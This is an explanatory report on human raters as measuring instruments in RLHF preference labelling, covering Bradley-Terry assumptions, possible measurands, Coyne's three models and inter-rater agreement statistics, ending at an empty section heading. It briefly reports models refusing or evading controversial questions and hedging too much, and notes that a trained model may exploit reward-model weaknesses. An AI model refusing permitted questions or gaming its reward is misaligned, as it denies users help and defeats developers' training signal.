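# Human Raters as Measuring Instruments in Preference Labelling for AI Training

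## What do raters do, and what would make their labels measurements?

In preference labelling, people judge the outputs of an AI model, and developers then train a model on those judgements. It is a central part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This report calls these people raters, though the literature also uses names such as annotators and labellers. A preference label records which of two outputs a rater judged better, or the score a rater gave a single output. Developers usually treat these labels as measurements of either how good an answer is or how much people like it.

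Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a typical comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on chatbots. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered with a name, Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and recent sources are worth checking. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

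Zuma left office in 2018, so the choice looks easy. But the training record holds only the prompt, the two answers and which one won. The label is the same whether the rater knew Zuma had left office, liked the longer answer or liked the cautious tone.

### From the rater's choice to the trained model

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) documents this process in unusual detail. The researchers, at the chip maker NVIDIA, built a dataset of 40,476 comparisons with more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Each rater saw a conversation and two answers from different models. Under the guidelines, raters were to skip unsuitable tasks, such as requests for medical advice, and rate each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness. They then compared the answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better)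 to +3 (the second is much better) and justified the choice in a sentence or two. The scale had no zero, so raters could not declare a tie, but they could mark both answers as invalid. They were allowed to use a search engine but not an AI model.

Wang and colleagues had three to five raters label each pair independently, then pooled the labels. They discarded any pair that even one rater had marked as invalid. For each remaining pair, they kept the three labels closest to one another and rounded their average, but dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. They take disagreement that large as a sign that the task was too subjective or that raters missed something important. Suppose five raters give +2, +2, +3, −1 and −3. The closest three are +2, +2 and +3, which average 2.33 and round to +2. Two of the five raters preferred the other answer, but the pooled label doesn't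 reflect this because the method treats outlying labels as errors rather than as second opinions.

Reducing ratings to binary labels loses information, as pooling does. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes early projects that collected preferences on an eight-point scale and then reduced them to "chosen" or "rejected". Lambert also points out that the chosen answer isn't necessarily correct, since both answers may be wrong.

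Developers use the pooled labels to train a reward model, usually a language model with its final layer modified so that it takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Training pushes the number for the chosen answer above the number for the rejected one. In the last stage, the model intended for users writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model because, as Liu and colleagues explain, the trained model may otherwise exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Raters don't look at any answers in this stage, but its effect can be large. In the NVIDIA project, training against the best of the new reward models raised a Llama model's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, from 62.4 to 87.0.

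Some methods skip the reward model and train the final model directly on the labels. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), although its mathematics still contains an implicit difference between two rewards (*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, 2026). Some developers do not use raters at all. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for an open model, took its prompts from an existing preference dataset but did not use the human labels in it, and took every reward from a reward model that another group had published. AI models also produce many preference labels now. According to Lambert, academic studies find that these labels perform about as well as human ones, while the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

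### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from choices to scores, developers need a rule that connects the two. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

A and B are two answers to the same prompt, and r_A and r_B are their scores, which can be any numbers, positive or negative. P is the probability that a rater picks A, and exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, P is 1/2. If A scores one point more than B, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so P is 1/1.37, or about 73%. A gap of two points gives 88%, and three points gives 95%.

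Training runs this calculation in reverse, from choices to scores, because nobody can observe the scores. The algorithm adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If 73 out of 100 raters pick A, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 1. Real datasets rarely contain 100 labels for one pair, so the reward model has to generalise from labels on other prompts and answers.

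Only the differences between a reward model's scores matter for fitting preference labels. Scores of 5 and 4 fit the labels exactly as well as 105 and 104, so a score of 5 has no meaning on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, concludes that a reward model is a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device".

The Bradley-Terry formula can be read as a model of how a rater chooses. The rater perceives the true gap between answers A and B plus some random error, and picks A whenever the sum is positive. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proves that the formula follows if the error has a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavy tails) of a fixed width. Anyone who uses the formula therefore makes several assumptions.

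One is that a single number can sum up each answer. That number has to absorb a great deal: Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, lists honesty, tone, format and length, along with the rater's psychology and culture and the design of the interface. Sometimes no set of numbers will do. Take three answers that differ in accuracy, clarity and brevity, and a rater who picks whichever answer is ahead on two of the three:

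| Rank on | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Clarity | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Brevity | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

This rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The rater follows a rule faithfully, but no scores can satisfy r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) names such cycles as one way real preferences violate the model.

The formula also has no term for the rater, so all raters share the same scores and the same spread of error, however careful they are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of rater effects among the assumptions that often fail in practice. In the example where 73 of 100 raters chose A, each rater might find the choice close and pick A about 73% of the time, or 73 raters might always pick A and 27 always pick B. The fitted gap is 1 in both cases, but only the first fits the assumption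 of a shared value with random error around it. More labels of the same kind do not show which case is true. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that pairwise choices cannot reveal how preferences are distributed among differing raters, and that identifying the distribution requires rankings of three or more answers.

Treating label noise as random is a further assumption, and some causes of the noise are not random. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) attributes the noise to subjective criteria, to the different weights raters give those criteria, and to the difficulty of perceiving small differences. Of these, only the difficulty of perception resembles random error in an instrument. A rater who cares more about brevity than others do, for example, will lean toward the shorter response in every pair.

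### A thermometer and a rater

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a group of international scientific and standards bodies, publishes the settled terms of metrology, the science of measurement. Its *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (JCGM, 2012) defines a quantity as a property whose magnitude can be expressed as a number and a reference. Temperature, for example, can be expressed as 21 degrees Celsius.

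When someone uses a thermometer to find the air temperature in a room, that temperature is the measurand, which JCGM defines as the "quantity intended to be measured". The thermometer is the instrument, and the number it shows is the reading. The word "intended" is there because an instrument may respond to something other than what its user had in mind. In JCGM's example, the measurand is the length of a steel rod at 20 °C, but the rod is in a room at 23 °C and has expanded slightly, so the reading needs a correction. Similarly, a thermometer in direct sunlight reads too high because the sun heats its bulb above the temperature of the air.

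Calibration means comparing an instrument's readings with known references and correcting for the difference. If a thermometer shows 2 °C in melting ice and 102 °C in boiling water at sea level, its owner can subtract two degrees from every later reading. Machine-learning researchers also use the word in a different sense, for the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

Two more terms come from psychological testing. Reliability is how closely repeated judgements of the same thing agree. Validity is how well a judgement reflects the property it is meant to measure. A thermometer that always reads two degrees high is perfectly reliable, and subtracting two degrees makes its readings accurate.

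When a rater takes the thermometer's place, the measurand might be the helpfulness of an answer to the person who wrote the prompt, and the reading is the preference label. The instrument includes the instructions and the screen layout as well as the rater, because they also affect the label. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes preference labels as judgements made under instructions, cultural context and time pressure. Calibration is harder for raters than for thermometers because helpfulness is a construct, a property that people can't observe directly and must infer from other things. A project can check its raters against reference labels that designers or experts fix in advance, but those labels are also human judgements, not a physical reference like the melting ice used to calibrate a thermometer.

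Reliability is easier to check. A project can show a rater the same pairs twice and count the matching labels (test-retest agreement), or show the same pairs to several raters (inter-rater agreement). High agreement is desirable but can mislead. If two raters always pick the longer answer, and each labels the same ten pairs twice, both kinds of agreement will be 100%. But if the longer answer is the more helpful one in only six of the ten pairs, their labels are right about helpfulness 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Hiring more such raters wouldn't help, because pooling labels cancels only the errors that vary from rater to rater, and these raters all make the same errors. Correcting for length wouldn't help either, because the labels contain little information about anything else.

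In *Position*, a paper arguing that RLHF may not capture genuine preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A rater who always reads it as "informative" can hold a real preference and show high test-retest agreement, even if the designers meant a different construct. Consistency checks alone cannot detect this mismatch.

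### What labels would need in order to count as measurements

Ghafouri and colleagues say RLHF rests on an implicit measurement model, in which people have preferences about answers, the labelling task captures them, and pooling the labels recovers the true signal. They consider this model reasonable when raters share an understanding of what they are evaluating, hold stable attitudes, and use an interface that doesn't distort their judgement. Many comparisons between a clearly good and a clearly bad answer plausibly meet these practical conditions, though philosophers dispute whether a person can be a measuring instrument at all.

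Labels can be measurements only if there is a defined measurand, the quantity they are intended to measure. *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology*, a commentary on JCGM's third edition, notes that the definition requires analysts to think clearly about what they are going to measure and to state it. For preference labels, the candidates include a fact about the answer, the designers' standards and the rater's own taste. Leaving the choice open can cause problems even within one narrow field. When Wang and colleagues trained a reward model only on their labels for computer code, it picked the correct program in just 54.8% of the coding pairs in a benchmark called JudgeBench, where guessing would give 50%. They suspect the cause was their instructions, which had raters weigh comments and coding style as well as correctness, while JudgeBench counts only correctness. If they are right,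 the labels may have been sound measurements of a different quantity from the one the benchmark tested.

Labels also have to be stable, though not perfectly repeatable. The Bradley-Terry model allows for random error, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on. The model cannot account for labels that vary because the rater has no preference or because the question is worded differently.

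The labels must also respond to the measurand and to little else. Metrologists call this selectivity, and one of JCGM's examples is a blood test for creatinine that is unaffected by glucose or protein levels. Similarly, a rater's label should not depend on which answer appears first on the screen. In the NVIDIA dataset, the average preference was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to +3, so the raters as a group hardly favoured either position. Individual raters could still have favoured opposite positions, because their biases would cancel out in the average.

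Finally, one rater's readings must be comparable with another's. Pairwise choices avoid part of the problem, because a harsh rater who would give both answers low marks can still say which is better. But raters may also differ in how strongly they state a preference. Two vendors supplied the raters for Wang and colleagues. Labels from one vendor's raters clustered around "better", in both directions, while the final labels from the other vendor's raters clustered around a tie. The researchers suggest that the first vendor may have trained its raters to give stronger verdicts, or that the second vendor's raters, who worked on the multilingual prompts, had easier prompts, which made the answers closer in quality. Each vendor's raters labelled a separate part of the dataset, so the labels are not enough to tell which explanation is right. To find out, both groups would have to label some of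 the same pairs.

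## What are preference labels supposed to measure?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether Margaret Thatcher was a good prime minister. Answer A goes through what her admirers and critics usually cite, such as trade-union reform, unemployment and the poll tax, and leaves the verdict to the user. Answer B makes the same points and concludes that she was, on the whole, a good prime minister. Some raters will find answer A balanced and others evasive. Whether either group is mistaken depends on what the developers want the label to measure.

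### Four possible measurands

One possibility is that preference labels should measure the quality of the answer. On this view, an answer's accuracy, fairness and completeness don't depend on what anyone thinks of it, so a rater can be wrong. If answer A gives a false unemployment figure, a historian is more likely to notice than most people. *Label from Somewhere* (2026), a study in which crowd workers explained how they reached their judgements, observes that developers routinely treat raters as interchangeable instruments for collecting "objective" labels. That practice makes most sense if the labels are meant to measure quality.

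The label could instead measure the rater's own preference. If a rater prefers answer B because it gives a straight verdict, a historian can't show that preference to be wrong. But this only works if the rater has a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues list political neutrality among the things raters may judge without a stable view. They cite opinion research which found that people hold a mix of considerations on political topics and answer from whichever ones come to mind. A rater who has just read about the miners' strike might therefore choose differently from one who has just read about the Falklands War. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that genuine preferences are stable, and also tend to predict what people choose and to fit with related attitudes.

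A third candidate is the preferences of a population, such as the share of British adults who would prefer answer A. Developers can estimate this by polling a sample. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose a favourite from four answers to each. The researchers curated three of the four answers to reflect different values, because models offer little variety by default. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their answers matched only 41% of the human preferences. Developers therefore need varied answers as well as a representative sample. If both answers about Thatcher withhold a verdict, for example, the labels cannot show that people wanted one.

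Developers can also ask raters to predict what other people prefer. For *CommunityBench* (2026), a benchmark that draws on Reddit content, three raters compared each pair of answers. They were told to avoid personal bias and judge only by a written profile of the relevant community.

Finally, the label could measure how well each answer meets the designers' standard, as the rater applies it. If the company's policy forbids its model from giving verdicts on politicians, answer A is the correct choice, even for a rater who dislikes the policy.

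The same rater can honestly give different labels depending on what the labels are supposed to measure. Suppose answer A is neutral but contains a false figure, while answer B gives a clear verdict. A rater who notices the error and likes clear verdicts would choose B both for quality and as a personal preference. But if the rater believes that most people want neutrality, and knows that company policy requires it, the same rater would choose A when asked what the population prefers or what meets the designers' standard.

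### Coyne's three models

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) asks instead why designers should act on what raters say, and offers three possible answers, called extension, evidence and authority.

Under the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to decide themselves. If the designers think a rater got the Thatcher pair wrong, they can overrule the rater, because the designers' view is the standard.

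Under the evidence model, a label can give designers a reason to change their minds. If several historians reject answer A because it contains a false figure, the designers would be irrational to ignore them. The evidence may concern a fact, as here, or what a community believes or prefers.

Under the authority model, labels bind the designers because of who the raters are, regardless of what they know. An authority's decision gives designers a reason to act directly, whereas evidence gives them a reason to believe something, from which they may infer a reason to act. Coyne compares the raters to a "mini-legislature". A lone crowd worker lacks this authority, but a group might acquire it if its members are a random or representative selection of the public and the designers consent, at least implicitly, to follow its decisions. One objection is that the raters answer to the company, which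 also sets up the process. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and then don't interfere with them. This shows that a body can be independent of its creator, but such agencies usually have legal protection from the governments that created them, and raters rarely have anything similar.

The three models do not correspond one-to-one with the four measurands. The extension model corresponds to the designers' standard, while the evidence model covers both quality and the preferences of a population. No model is specific to the rater's own preference, which counts as one response in a poll under the evidence model and as one vote under the authority model.

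If preference labels are used to authorise a model's behaviour, they have no measurand, the quantity a measurement is intended to determine. They work like a parliament's vote on a bill, which decides whether the bill becomes law. Clerks can miscount the votes, but there is no earlier answer for a correct count to match. A developer who defends a model's behaviour by saying that a representative group chose it can't also present the group's labels as accurate measurements of how the model ought to behave.

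Coyne derives different design choices from each model. The table splits the evidence model in two, as Coyne does, and adapts the sample instructions to the Thatcher example.

| | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about a community's views | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing raters | People likely to judge as the designers would | People with relevant knowledge | A representative sample, or people who are good at detecting the community's views | A random or representative group |
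| Wording instructions | Which answer best fits company policy? | Given what you know, which answer is more accurate? | Which answer would most people find fairer? | As a representative of the public, should the model give verdicts on politicians? |
| Checking labels | Designers' reference labels and inter-rater agreement | Inter-rater agreement | Neither | Neither |
| Pooling labels | Usually the majority label, with disagreement as noise | The majority label is defensible | The share of raters choosing each answer | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

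The case for majority labels on factual questions rests on Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. If raters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority is right more often than a single rater. Five raters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 84% of the time. But if each rater is right less than half the time, the majority does worse than a single rater. If a popular myth means that each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority of five is right 32% of the time.

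Majority labels are a poor fit for measuring a community's view. Suppose 60% of the public prefer answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the individual labels imply a gap of about 0.4 between the two answers' scores. If the developers keep only the majority verdict, every label for this pair favours A, and training keeps widening the gap. The scores then no longer reflect how divided the public is.

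### What OpenAI and Anthropic said in 2022

Coyne uses the three models to classify early papers on RLHF. The main example of the extension model is OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which trained GPT-3 to follow instructions with the help of about 40 contractors. Coyne quotes the researchers' statement that "we are aligning to our preferences" and notes that they screened raters partly by how well the raters' labels agreed with the researchers' own.

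Both points are accurate, but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a more mixed account. It lists several groups whose preferences shaped the model, starting with the raters, then the researchers, then OpenAI's customers. Coyne quotes the sentence about the researchers. The researchers also asked raters to infer what the user who wrote each prompt intended. A user's intention is a fact about somebody else, so a label that tracks it looks more like evidence than extension.

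The instructions for the final evaluations had raters rely on the company's definitions, the facts and their own taste. They defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" at length, with examples. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, for instance, the model should reject the premise. Answering "It's not totally clear" is a factual failing, because she never went to jail. For borderline cases, the instructions had raters ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

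Raters also worked to different priorities at different stages of the project. They put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same rater could correctly prefer one answer in training and the other in evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues also told raters to reward epistemic humility, and they suspect this is partly why the model hedged too much. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. A rater following that instruction has a reason to choose answer A about Thatcher for its humility rather than for what it says about her.

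Coyne's main example is an Anthropic project from the same year, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote that for the most part they "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". They chose their regular raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking. Coyne takes this to mean they valued the raters' independent judgement.

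The original paper only partly supports that reading. Bai and colleagues also write that they let raters' common sense "define" helpful and harmless behaviour, and people who define a standard are closer to exercising authority than to giving evidence. By Coyne's test, though, these raters had no authority, because the researchers did not select them to represent the public. At one stage, roughly 20 people provided about 80% of the data. The project also had elements of extension, since its detailed instructions included graded sample answers and a rule that raters should never reward the model for inventing the price of a flight.

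A follow-up project shows that changing raters' instructions can change what a score measures, even when its name stays the same. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that the earlier assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and that it gave evasive replies to harmful requests because raters had rewarded such replies. When raters compared the new models, the researchers told them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. According to the paper, this instruction is why the harmlessness scores of two older models, one trained only to be helpful and the other to be both helpful and harmless, were not further apart.

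Coyne's clearest example of authority is jury learning, a 2022 method that lets a developer decide which groups of raters determine a classifier's output, and in what proportions.

### Mixing the models

Coyne thinks many labelling projects combine the models in ways that do not work, and identifies three problems. Self-defeat occurs when parts of a project undermine each other. For example, developers may want to learn a community's standards but remove raters who disagree with the designers. Fragmentation results from vague instructions. If one rater labels the Thatcher pair by company policy, another by personal taste and another by a guess at public opinion, the pooled label does not measure any one thing. Misattribution occurs when a developer's public account of the labelling is inaccurate. A company might say that a representative panel decided how its model discusses politicians,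 when the company had trained the panel on its own examples. The raters would then appear responsible for decisions that the company still controlled.

Some of Coyne's examples are more convincing than others. Coyne sees minor self-defeat in the InstructGPT screening because it tested whether candidates could spot sensitive speech and asked which groups' sensitivities they felt able to judge. But the researchers scored the spotting test against their own labels, as recommended under the extension model. Coyne also cites the instruction to make sure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" as a source of fragmentation, without mentioning the long definitions that follow it. The rule for borderline cases is a better example because it encourages each rater to use a personal standard.

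Coyne thinks some mixtures are coherent, but not authority and extension, because raters cannot be independent of designers who train them to agree and overrule them when they don't. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, except when the designers' standard refers to something other than their own judgment. For example, if the company's policy is to do whatever the British public considers fair, the project should be run largely as a poll. This exception arguably covers the InstructGPT screening, since the researchers wanted raters who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups.

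The most plausible mixture combines authority and evidence. Coyne borrows a jury analogy from the philosopher David Estlund, who argues that people have reason to accept a verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because of how jurors are chosen.

Coyne mainly recommends splitting labelling into separate questions, each with its own raters and checks. For the Thatcher pair, people with relevant knowledge would judge accuracy, the designers would settle the tone, and a representative group would decide whether the model should give verdicts on politicians at all. Coyne also applies the authority model to whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Coyne accepts that there is a fact of the matter, but argues that refusing raises questions of democratic legitimacy. In OpenAI's instruction about Hillary Clinton, by contrast,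 the designers required the model to state the fact. The two approaches are partly compatible, since a representative group could decide whether a model discusses elections, but "nobody knows who won" would be inaccurate however the group voted.

If the labels are split up, developers still have to decide how much weight to give each one. Coyne acknowledges this and suggests that choosing the weights is itself a matter for extension, evidence or authority.

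### When agreement between raters is a useful check

According to Coyne, inter-rater agreement is an appropriate check under extension and for evidence about facts, but "clearly out of place" for evidence about a population's preferences and under authority. If 60% of the public prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, two people drawn at random will agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), even if both report their preferences perfectly. A developer who removed dissenting raters until everyone agreed would conclude that the whole public prefers A. A better check is to compare two random samples of, say, 1,000 people. About 60% of each sample should prefer A, and the two results should usually be within four or five percentage points of each other.

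The claim is too broad, however, when raters predict a community's views instead of serving as a sample of it. The raters for *CommunityBench* all worked from the same written profile. If they disagreed, either someone had misread the profile or the profile did not settle the question, and a developer would want to know about both. When introducing the evidence model, Coyne distinguishes between detecting a community's views and representing them, but advises against agreement checks in both cases.

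Under extension, agreement among raters is a suitable but indirect check, because they can all misread a policy in the same way. Comparing their labels with the designers' reference labels is more direct, provided that the designers agree with each other, which they may not. Ouyang and colleagues cite an earlier summarization project in which researchers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

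Low agreement on factual questions can also have causes other than poor rating. In the helpful-and-harmless project, Bai and colleagues had raters review each other's conversations and found that those who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. Coyne treats the project's lack of screening by agreement as a sign that it followed the evidence model. This is weak support, because Coyne also considers agreement a suitable check for evidence about facts. Bai and colleagues explain that standard checks were hard to adapt to open-ended conversations with models that kept changing.

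If raters have the authority to decide which answer is better, a split vote among them is not a defect. Developers might still include a pair in which one answer is gibberish, to check whether raters are reading at all. Test-retest agreement matters whether a label is treated as a measurement or a decision, because a rater whose preferred answer changes whenever the two swap places on the screen has provided neither.

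### Whether one label can serve several purposes

When a pair is easy, the same label can serve several purposes, so developers do not need to choose between them. If answer B were gibberish, for example, answer A would be the better one on all four measurands. Developers can also partly avoid the choice when they pool labels. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends keeping each rater's label, so that a reward model can represent a range of preferences instead of a single score. With the individual labels, developers could report a majority verdict for one purpose and a 60–40 split for another.

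But pooling the labels differently can't change who the raters were or what they were asked. If they chose answer A because company policy forbids verdicts, their labels show how well they understood the policy, and reweighting can't recover which answer they would have preferred to read. The views of raters whom a project dismissed for disagreeing are missing altogether. Developers who want to measure both preference and compliance can ask the same raters which answer they prefer and which one fits the policy, and store the two labels separately. This costs more per pair, so it makes most sense for prompts like the one about Thatcher, where the two labels are likely to differ.

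## How far do raters agree with one another?

A simple count of matching labels is hard to interpret, because raters who clicked at random would also match on some pairs. Statisticians have devised several coefficients that correct for these chance matches. Papers on preference labels use different coefficients, so their figures are rarely directly comparable.

### Agreement beyond chance

Percentage agreement is the share of items that two raters label alike. Raters who toss coins to choose between two answers will match about 50% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far raters have got beyond that level:

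kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often the raters would match if each assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 when the raters match on every item, 0 when they match only as often as chance predicts, and negative when they match less often than that.

Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs, each picks the first answer 50 times, and their labels match on 80 pairs. By chance, both would pick the first answer on 25% of pairs and both would pick the second on another 25%, so the expected agreement is 50%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.60.

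Now suppose the same raters check 100 answers for dangerous medical advice. Each passes 90 answers and flags 10, and their labels again match on 80. The expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11.

The negative kappa reflects a real failure to agree, because the raters flagged 20 answers between them and never the same one. Their 80% agreement is the lowest possible for two raters who each flag 10 answers in 100. But neither rater was necessarily careless. One may have flagged every wrong dose, and the other every answer that failed to recommend seeing a doctor. Kappa also depends on only a few flags here. If five of each rater's ten flags had fallen on the same answers, agreement would have been 90% and kappa 0.44.

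Two raters can agree on almost every item and still have a kappa near zero, as happened with *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark that tests when a model should use what it remembers about a user. Two raters checked its test material. On one question they matched 97.75% of the time, but the agreement expected by chance was 97.77%, so kappa was −0.010. On another, one rater accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199, which gives a kappa of exactly 0. The raters agreed that most of the material was sound, but their labels contain almost no evidence on whether they would recognise the same faults.

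In *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), crowd workers judged actions that an AI agent might take on a user's behalf, such as sending a message. Raters agreed on 78.4% of labels for whether a response leaked private information, with a kappa of 0.558. They agreed on 75.8% of labels for whether a response left out something relevant, but with a kappa of only 0.120. Raters marked only 16.5% of responses as leaving something out, so they would have agreed on about 72% of labels by chance. Tamber and colleagues attribute the low kappa largely to this imbalance, and report that the majority label matched their reference labels better than kappa implies. Still, individual raters agreed only slightly more often than chance on which responses left something out. They could see the two responses but not the emails and records the agent had consulted, which would have made omissions hard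 to spot.

### Coefficients for scales and larger groups

Plain kappa counts all disagreements equally, so "slightly better" versus "much better" counts as much as "much better" versus "much worse". Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with the distance between the two labels, then compares the average penalty with the one expected by chance. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the distance squared, so a one-point gap has a penalty of 1 and a six-point gap has a penalty of 36. With linear weights, the penalties are 1 and 6.

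The choice of weights in kappa can change how much raters appear to agree. For *TADDLE* (2026), a project on detecting poor peer reviews, two raters scored 90 reviews on a five-point scale. Kappa for the same scores was 0.73 with quadratic weights and 0.56 with linear ones.

Weighting disagreements by their size is also awkward for preference labels. On the NVIDIA scale from −3 to +3, labels of −1 and +1 are two points apart, and so are +1 and +3. If the weights depend only on distance, both disagreements count equally. But the raters who chose −1 and +1 prefer different answers, while those who chose +1 and +3 prefer the same one. Only the first kind of disagreement matters for a reward model that learns just which answer won.

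Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, with missing labels, and with categories, ranks or numerical scores. It estimates chance from all the raters' labels pooled, whereas Cohen's kappa uses how often each rater gives each label. In the two examples with 80% agreement, alpha is 0.60 and −0.11, the same as kappa to two decimal places. Fleiss' kappa also handles several raters and is designed for labels without an order.

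Numerical scores allow another measure of agreement, the intraclass correlation (ICC). Its common form for single raters, ICC(2,1), is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between items. Suppose raters score the helpfulness of a batch of answers, and the variance of the scores is 4. Differences between the answers account for 2 of this, differences in the raters' severity (a stable tendency to score lower than others) for 0.5, and everything else for 1.5. The ICC is 2/4, or 0.5. If the same raters then score answers of more similar quality, so that differences between the answers account for only 0.5, the ICC falls to 0.5/2.5, or 0.2, even though the raters are no worse than before.

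An ordinary correlation ignores how harshly each rater scores. A rater who always scores one point below a colleague correlates perfectly with that colleague, but the gap lowers their intraclass correlation (ICC). Published ICCs vary widely. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an ICC of 0.953 for three raters who scored how positive or negative 80 sentences were. *SteuerLLM* (2026) reports 0.367 for three people with a background in tax law who graded 20 statements from exam answers.

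Papers often describe these coefficients with words such as "moderate" (0.41 to 0.60) and "substantial" (0.61 to 0.80). The statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed these bands in 1977 and acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, asked for 0.80 and accepted values down to 0.667 only for tentative conclusions. An alpha of 0.70 would therefore be "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but support only tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard. In *PrivacyAlign*, raters matched 78.1% of the time on which response they preferred and 78.4% of the time on leaks, but Tamber and colleagues call the agreement on preferences "substantial" and the agreement on leaks "moderate" because the kappas were 0.606 and 0.558. No cut-off can settle whether agreement is good enough for a particular use. Thousands of noisy labels may be enough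 to train a reward model, but a few dozen would not justify dismissing a rater.

### The early figures

The first well-known RLHF projects reported agreement as percentages. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters compared two summaries of a Reddit post on a nine-point scale, and two raters counted as agreeing if they preferred the same summary. Raters agreed with each other 72% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed among themselves, so inexperience alone can't explain the disagreement. The researchers agreed least often, about 65% of the time, when both summaries came from the same model, and about 80% of the time when one came from a model and the other from a person. On comparisons they had discussed with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time.

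Ouyang and colleagues had their raters rank four to nine outputs for each prompt. These raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Raters in a separate group, who had not taken the screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. The screened raters were therefore less consistent than the unscreened ones, though consistency was not the main aim of screening.

The helpful-and-harmless project had the lowest figure, an average of about 63%, but Bai and colleagues measured agreement between raters and researchers, not among raters. Their datasets omit comparisons in which the rater expressed only the weakest preference. If each answer wins half the time, 63% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.26, 72% to 0.44, and 77.3% to 0.55.

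Two raters can agree on about 73% of pairs for very different reasons. Every pair may have a better answer, which each rater independently picks 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). Or the raters may always agree on 46% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, matching on half of those (0.46 + 0.54/2 = 0.73).

In the summarisation data, raters seem to disagree more about some pairs than others. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report one pair of summaries for which 22 votes split evenly and another in which one summary received all 22. They argue that agreement depends heavily on the gap in quality between the two outputs, so a project can raise its agreement rate by choosing easier pairs.

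Selecting for high agreement may not produce a better reward model. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models on 2,000 pairs each and tested them on a random sample of other pairs. The model trained on pairs with a spread of agreement levels was the most accurate, ahead of the one trained on the highest-agreement pairs, and the one trained on the lowest-agreement pairs did worst. In the original project, leaving out raters with poor agreement had not improved the reward model either.

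### What filtering does to the figures

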